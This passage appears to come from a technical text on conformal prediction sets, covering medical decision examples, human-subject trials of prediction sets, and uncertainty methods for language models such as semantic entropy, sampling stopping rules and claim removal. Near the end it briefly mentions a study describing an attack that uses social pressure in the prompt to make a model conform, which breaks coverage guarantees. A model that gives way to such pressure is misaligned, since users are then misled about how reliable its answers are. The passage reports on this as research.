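| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of melanoma | 0.06 | 0.03 |
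| Cost of a missed melanoma | 10 | 50 |
| Average cost of sending home | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Choice from the probability | Send home | Biopsy |
| Prediction set | Harmless, melanoma | Harmless |
| Choice from the worst case in the set | Biopsy | Send home |

For patient 1, the worst-case rule compares a loss of 10 for a missed melanoma with a loss of 1 for a biopsy, so it leads to a biopsy even though melanoma is improbable. For patient 2, the set excludes melanoma, so the rule doesn't account for it, however large the loss from a missed case. Worst-case decisions from a set are therefore not always more cautious than decisions based on probabilities. If the probabilities are correct, using them gives a lower average loss for both kinds of patient. If 15% of patients like patient 1 actually have melanoma, sending them home gives an average loss of 1.5, so a biopsy is better.

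Kiyani and colleagues compared the two approaches on chest X-rays with four possible conditions and four actions. Choosing the action with the highest expected benefit under calibrated probabilities gave the best average result, but it led to no action for more than 60% of patients with COVID-19. Their method, which builds the sets around the benefits of each action, reduced that share to below 10% at α = 0.02 and lowered the average benefit by less than 5%.

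The size of this difference depends on the benefits assigned to each action. Taking no action was worth 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while further tests were worth 4 for a healthy patient and 8 for one with COVID-19. If these are the only two diagnoses, no action has a higher expected benefit than testing until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43%. If ignoring COVID-19 were worth −50 instead of 0, this threshold would drop to 9%. Realistic values for the harm of a serious mistake can therefore provide some of the same protection as sets.

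This comparison also assumes that the action does not change the outcome being predicted. A treatment can change whether a patient recovers, and if it does, the set has to cover the outcome under the chosen action. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) shows how to measure this coverage in a randomised trial. Suppose that for 45% of treated patients, the decision rule recommends treatment and the set contains the outcome. For 46% of untreated patients, it recommends no treatment and the set contains the outcome. Because the trial assigned treatment at random, the two shares add up to the rule's coverage, 91%.

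### Experiments with people

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial of whether sets help people choose the right label. The researchers assigned 450 people to one of three tasks and one of three conditions, with 50 people in each combination. Within each task, one group had no help, another saw the model's three most probable labels, and the third saw a conformal set built with the regularised score. The researchers matched the coverage of the conformal sets to that of the three-label lists and told participants the coverage.

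The table gives effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference in mean accuracy divided by the standard deviation between people. Values around 0.5 count as medium and those around 0.8 as large.

| Task | Model's accuracy | Average conformal set | d, conformal set against no help | d, conformal set against three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photographs | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions in online comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
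| Types of names in sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six differences were statistically significant. For emotions, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. Conformal sets made people clearly faster only at classifying names.

The benefit came partly from smaller sets. When another 50 people did the emotions task with larger conformal sets, averaging 2.77 labels, their accuracy was 56.9%. People gained most from one-label sets. In the photograph task, people tended to do worse with help than without it on classes where the model did badly.

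Nobody in the trial saw the model's probabilities or the order of its labels, so the trial does not show that sets are better than confidence scores. It also does not show that people should make the final choice in these tasks, because the model's top label alone was more accurate than people with conformal sets for both emotions and names.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal sets with probabilities. In their preregistered online experiment, 600 people each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 4 ordinary and 12 heavily distorted. Participants saw either no predictions, the top label with its probability, the top ten labels with their probabilities, or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target.

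People were less accurate with sets than with ranked labels and probabilities on ordinary photographs, where the model's probabilities were well calibrated, but more accurate with sets on distorted photographs, where the model made more mistakes. Hullman and colleagues put this advantage at only about 4 percentage points. The distortion removed the coverage guarantee, but the sets grew enough to keep coverage good. This fits the theory that probabilities are more useful when they are right, though the displays also differed in how many labels they showed. Participants were willing to pay about the same for each display, so their preferences were a poor indicator of which one helped.

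Both experiments measured accuracy, which counts all mistakes equally, so they cannot show which display leads to better decisions when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, who had less reason than a specialist to disagree with the model.

### Requiring people to choose from the set

In these experiments, people could choose a label outside the set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed forbidding this in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), the reason is that good results would otherwise depend on people knowing when to choose a label outside the set.

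If a person must choose from the set, their accuracy is the coverage multiplied by how often they pick the right label when the set contains it. Suppose that at 95% coverage the sets are large and the person picks correctly from 80% of the sets that contain the right label, so their overall accuracy is 76%. At 90% coverage, smaller sets might raise that rate to 90%, for an overall accuracy of 81%. At 80% coverage, a rate of 95% would give only 76%. The best coverage target therefore depends on the person as well as the model, and it need not be the highest.

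Straitouri and colleagues tested the idea only in simulations. A follow-up, *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), included a study in which people chose among 16 labels. They were more accurate when they had to choose from the set than when they could choose freely. The paper also gives a faster way to find the best target. The method assumes that someone who picks the right label from a large set would also pick it from any smaller set that contains it. Under this assumption, one answer shows what would have happened at many other targets, so comparing 1,000 targets once takes about 10 answers instead of 1,000. No experiment can check the assumption directly, because someone who has answered a question with one set has already seen the question when they answer it with another.

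The restriction harms people who would have been right on their own but whose set leaves out the true label. If sets miss the true label in 10% of cases, and a person working alone would get 40% of those right, the system causes a mistake in 4% of all cases. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) show in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* how to keep this share below a chosen limit. Their method needs only answers that people gave without help, but it relies on a similar untestable assumption. With data from two studies of human predictions, they found a trade-off between accuracy and this harm. The target with the highest average accuracy may therefore be unacceptable where a person has to answer for mistakes they would not have made alone.

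## Prediction sets and confidence for language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a softmax distribution over its vocabulary. Split conformal prediction works unchanged when the possible answers form a short list, as in a multiple-choice exam. For free text, both conformal prediction and entropy need a new definition of what counts as an answer.

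### Multiple-choice questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*. They used LLaMA-13B on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options each. They applied softmax to only the next-token logits for the letters A, B, C and D. Each prompt contained one solved example, which can affect the answer, so they averaged the probabilities over ten prompts with different examples. They then used the probability score, with half of each subject's questions as the calibration set.

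Coverage met the 90% target in all 16 subjects, but many sets were large. The last row gives the average size for random scores that ignore the question:

| Subject | Average set size, 90% target | Average set size, 80% target |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Computer security | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Business ethics | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| College chemistry | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Formal logic | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Random scores | 3.6 | 3.2 |

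The model's probabilities were thus about as useful as random numbers for chemistry and logic, although the coverage guarantee held. Some of the sets may have been larger than necessary. Average coverage was 94% for management questions, while the theorem allows at most 92% with 50 or more calibration questions and no ties. The code may therefore have set the threshold slightly too high.

The softmax probabilities were fairly well calibrated on average. Expected calibration error ranged from 1% for high school biology to 7% for marketing, although the gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger at some confidence levels. In every subject, the model's first choice was right more often when the prediction set was small.

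Coverage also matched the theory in later models. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small models on four collections of questions. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, coverage averaged 90.2% against a 90% target when calibration and test used the same settings.

### What changes with free text

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts, so no procedure can score them all. Many of these texts also mean the same thing. If "Paris" is the right answer, "It's Paris" is right too, and a prediction set with five wordings of one answer contains only one distinct answer.

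*On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (Ulmer, 2024) proposes building a separate prediction set for each token. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the method uses a version of conformal prediction that doesn't require exchangeability. But coverage for individual tokens does not ensure the same coverage for whole answers. If each set contained the right token with an independent probability of 90%, all 20 sets for a 20-token answer would contain the right tokens only about 12% of the time.

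The probability of a whole answer s to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, or in logarithms

ln P(s | x) = Σ_i ln P(s_i | s₁, …, s_{i−1}, x)

Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities, so researchers often divide the sum of the token log-probabilities by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that this adjustment works fairly well in practice but has little theoretical justification.

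Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as content. A model that always names the same city can still spread its probability over many sentences. Token probabilities can also understate uncertainty when a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The probability of the final answer is then conditional on that reasoning, so it can be close to 1 even if the model would reason differently and reach another answer on another attempt.

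### Token entropy and semantic entropy

Token entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues call naive entropy, treats every wording as a separate outcome. Semantic entropy first groups the wordings by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model makes this judgement.
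3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals.

A simpler version uses each group's share of the sampled answers instead of token probabilities. Suppose four of ten answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris", two are "The capital is Paris" and one is "Lyon". The entropy over wordings is 1.28 nats, but the entropy over meanings, with shares of 0.9 and 0.1, is 0.33 nats. If the ten answers instead named four different cities in the same proportions, both entropies would be 1.28 nats.

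Farquhar and colleagues tested how well several signals separated right from wrong answers, using six models and five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for token entropy. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and using the probability of "true", gave 69.8%. A classifier trained on the model's internal features gave 68.7% and did worse on questions from a different source than its training questions. Semantic entropy needs no such training, but choosing a cutoff for a particular error rate would still require labelled answers.

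The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. When one model answered a question about a launch date, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The procedure put them in separate groups, so the entropy was high.

A more serious limitation is that semantic entropy detects only errors that vary between samples. If a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. The models in their main test, such as LLaMA 2, are now old, and confabulations may make up a different share of errors in current models.

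### When token probabilities are unavailable

Providers decide whether to expose a commercial model's token probabilities, and they can change that decision. Farquhar and colleagues used answer shares for GPT-4 because they could not obtain its token probabilities when they ran their experiments, although these were available by the time the paper appeared in June 2024. On the other models, the version with answer shares performed about as well as the one with probabilities. Using answer shares requires generating several answers per question instead of one.

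Conformal prediction can also use answer frequencies. Ye (2025), in *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control*, built sets for MMLU and MMLU-Pro from how often a model chose each option, and kept the miss rate at the chosen error level. The sets shrank as the error level rose, which Ye takes as evidence that set size measures uncertainty. This is weak evidence, because raising the error level can only lower the threshold, so the sets would shrink even with random scores.

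*Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to questions about videos, including open-ended ones. One calibration step finds how many answers to sample so that at least one is correct with probability 1 − α. A second finds how frequent an answer must be to stay in the set, with its own error level β. The total miss rate is at most α + β − αβ, which is 19% if both levels are 10%. On one multiple-choice collection, GPT-4o mini was 73% accurate and its sets averaged 1.14 answers, while VideoLLaMA-7B was 38% accurate and its sets averaged 2.81.

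The method assumes that the model eventually produces a correct answer to every calibration question. If an analyst drops the questions where it never does, the result applies only to questions the model can answer correctly.

### Sampling until a stopping rule is met

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, replace the search through all possible answers with repeated sampling:

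1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below a cutoff λ₂, or if its similarity to an answer already in the set is above a cutoff λ₁. Otherwise, add it to the set.
3. Stop if a confidence score for the whole set has reached a third cutoff, λ₃, or if the sampling budget has run out. Otherwise, return to step 1.

The quality estimate can be the answer's length-adjusted probability, and the confidence score can be the highest quality estimate in the set or the sum of all the estimates. The budget in the experiments was 20 samples.

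The analyst chooses the three cutoffs together with labelled prompts. For each candidate setting, the procedure builds a set for every calibration prompt and counts the sets without an acceptable answer. It then applies the binomial test described for abstention cutoffs in the previous section, again stopping at the first failure. With 1,000 prompts for the test, an error level ε of 0.10 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, a setting passes if at most 84 sets are misses. Among the settings that pass, the procedure prefers those that give small sets and waste few samples. The guarantee is

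P( P(the set contains an acceptable answer | calibration set) ≥ 1 − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

*Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (2025) instead aims for ordinary marginal coverage. Its prediction sets contain generated outputs, such as programs, and a set of programs counts as covering if at least one of them passes all its tests.

An answer counts as "acceptable" if it meets the analyst's labelling rule. For trivia questions, Quach and colleagues required an exact match with a reference answer. For chest X-ray reports, another program had to assign the same 14 labels to the generated report as to the radiologist's. A report could pass this check and still contain an error outside those labels. An overly strict rule is safer, because the guarantee then also holds for the broader class of answers that are really acceptable.

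In the experiments, the average miss rate never exceeded the target. On trivia questions, stopping rules based on token probabilities gave sets that were, averaged over the error levels tested, less than half as large as those from a rule that only counted samples. For X-ray reports and news summaries, the counting rule gave sets of competitive size but wasted more samples.

### When no sampled answer is correct

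The stopping rule cannot add an answer that the model never produces. Suppose each sample independently has a 0.30 probability of being correct. Seven samples are then enough to include a correct answer at least 90% of the time. If the probability is 0.05 instead, reaching 90% takes 45 samples, more than twice the budget of 20.

During calibration, a prompt with no acceptable answer among its samples counts as a miss. If 15% of prompts produce no acceptable answer within 20 samples, no setting can reach 90% coverage. The test will almost certainly reject every setting, so the method will return none rather than give a false guarantee. The analyst then has to accept a higher error level, allow more samples or use a better model.

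After a successful calibration, a new prompt can still get an empty set if every sample fails the quality check. It can also get a set of only wrong answers, which looks the same as a set that contains a correct one.

*C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi et al., 2026) describes the same limit in a method for training language models. The method samples answers to each training question until the conformal set contains a single answer. A model that solves only 40% of calibration questions within the budget cannot reach 90% coverage, so the method raises the error level to about 0.65 and lowers it as the model improves.

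### Removing claims from an answer

A long answer can be mostly right and contain one false statement. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, return one answer instead of a set and remove the claims most likely to be false:

1. Generate an answer and split it into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, such as the number of five other sampled answers that support it.
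3. Remove every claim that scores below a threshold.
4. Merge the remaining claims into a new answer.

To calibrate the threshold, people label each claim in the answers to n calibration prompts as true or false. For each prompt, the analyst finds the lowest threshold at which all remaining claims are true. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a score of 2 is false. That threshold is 3, which also removes the true claim with a score of 1.

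These safe thresholds take the place of nonconformity scores. With 19 calibration prompts and a target of 80%, the method uses the 16th smallest. If that is 4, later answers keep only claims that at least four of the five other answers support. The usual proof by ranks then gives

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

This probability applies to whole answers, so at a target of 80%, up to one answer in five may still contain a false claim. Like marginal coverage, it is also an average, so coverage can be low for hard prompts even when the average meets the target, as *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) warns.

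An empty answer counts as correct because it contains no false claim. The method can therefore succeed even when every claim in an answer is wrong, by removing them all, whereas the sampling method fails if no sample is correct. The guarantee does not require the remaining text to answer the question. In one example, GPT-4 got one of three terms in a sum wrong. The method removed that step and the wrong total, leaving a partial solution for the user to finish.

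Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method with GPT-4 on 50 prompts from each of three collections and labelled the claims by hand. For short biographies, the method raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to 80% by removing about half of the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points by removing a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved about the same increase by removing a tenth.

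Because the calibration sets were small, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits. Scoring claims by how often they appeared in other answers worked better than asking GPT-4 for a confidence value.

Removing a step from an argument can leave later steps without support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining steps to be coherent as well as correct. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids removing steps by calibrating the distribution from which the model draws its answers.

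### How the methods compare

The conformal step also turns a ranking of free-text answers into a stated error rate, but it cannot improve a poor confidence score. Suppose the only score for a claim is how many of five other answers repeat it, and 20% of calibration answers contain a false claim that all five repeat. To keep 90% of answers free of false claims, the threshold has to be so high that it removes every claim from every answer, which satisfies the guarantee but leaves the user with no information.

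Recent experiments provide little evidence on whether a conformal method or an entropy cutoff works better in practice. All six procedures that Doula and Mühlhäuser compared are conformal. Fayyazi and colleagues compared their stopping rule with fixed and adaptive numbers of samples during training. Their rule used 49% to 70% fewer samples than drawing a fixed number, with about the same accuracy. This shows that conformal sets can reduce computation, but the comparison did not test how well they warn of wrong answers. A fair test would apply both methods to the same sampled answers and compare how many correct answers each keeps at the same error rate.

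### New subjects, prompts and settings

A calibration set drawn from one subject may not give the intended coverage on another. When Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, coverage was about 83% instead of 90%. Coverage fell less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt likelihood-ratio weighting to this problem. They can't feasibly estimate a ratio of densities directly from text, so they first convert each prompt into several hundred numbers that represent its meaning. A classifier then estimates the weights from these numbers in the usual way.

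Lin and colleagues replace a new prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight so that the prompt's own weight can't make the threshold infinite. If the calibration weights sum to 100 and the largest is 5, this reduces a new prompt with a weight of 25 from 20% of the total weight to 4.8%, which is below an error level of 10%. On MMLU, their method gave more reliable coverage than the standard one, especially when the subjects differed greatly.

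Weighting cannot help if the question stays the same and something else in the prompt changes the model's answer. The question is as likely as before, so the likelihood ratio is 1. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which uses social pressure to make the model conform.

Coverage also depends on settings outside the prompt. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the questions and trained models the same but varied the softmax temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. For MMLU-Pro, they tested models with a temperature of 0.5 and strong quantization. Thresholds calibrated under the 11 other combinations of temperature and quantization gave an average coverage of 63.9%, and the worst gave 50.8%.

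Changing the temperature alone can have this effect. With a probability cutoff of 0.28, the output (0.60, 0.30, 0.05, 0.05) gets a set of two labels. At a temperature of 0.5, the second probability falls to 0.20, so the set loses that label although the model is unchanged. Coverage fell most at low temperatures, but the effect varied widely between models and question collections, and some mismatches raised coverage. An analyst who knows the possible settings in advance can calibrate for each one and use the most permissive threshold, which makes the sets larger.

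### Why exchangeability is hard to maintain

People who use a language model ask follow-up questions that depend on its earlier answers, and they rephrase a request when they dislike the result, so their prompts are not independent draws from a fixed collection. Quach and colleagues explicitly exclude conversations with several turns from their guarantee for this reason. Prompts also change as people find new uses for a model, and a calibration set collected earlier contains no examples of those uses.

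A model update changes the scores even if the prompts stay the same. A threshold computed from the old model's outputs has no guarantee for the new model, so the analyst has to run the new model on the calibration prompts and recompute the threshold. Fayyazi and colleagues do this at regular intervals because their model changes throughout training. A customer of a commercial model may not know when an update or a change of settings requires a new threshold.

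Recalibrating for a new model takes little work on multiple-choice questions, since the correct letters stay the same. Methods that remove claims take more work to maintain, because the new model's answers contain new claims, which someone has to check before the threshold can be trusted again.
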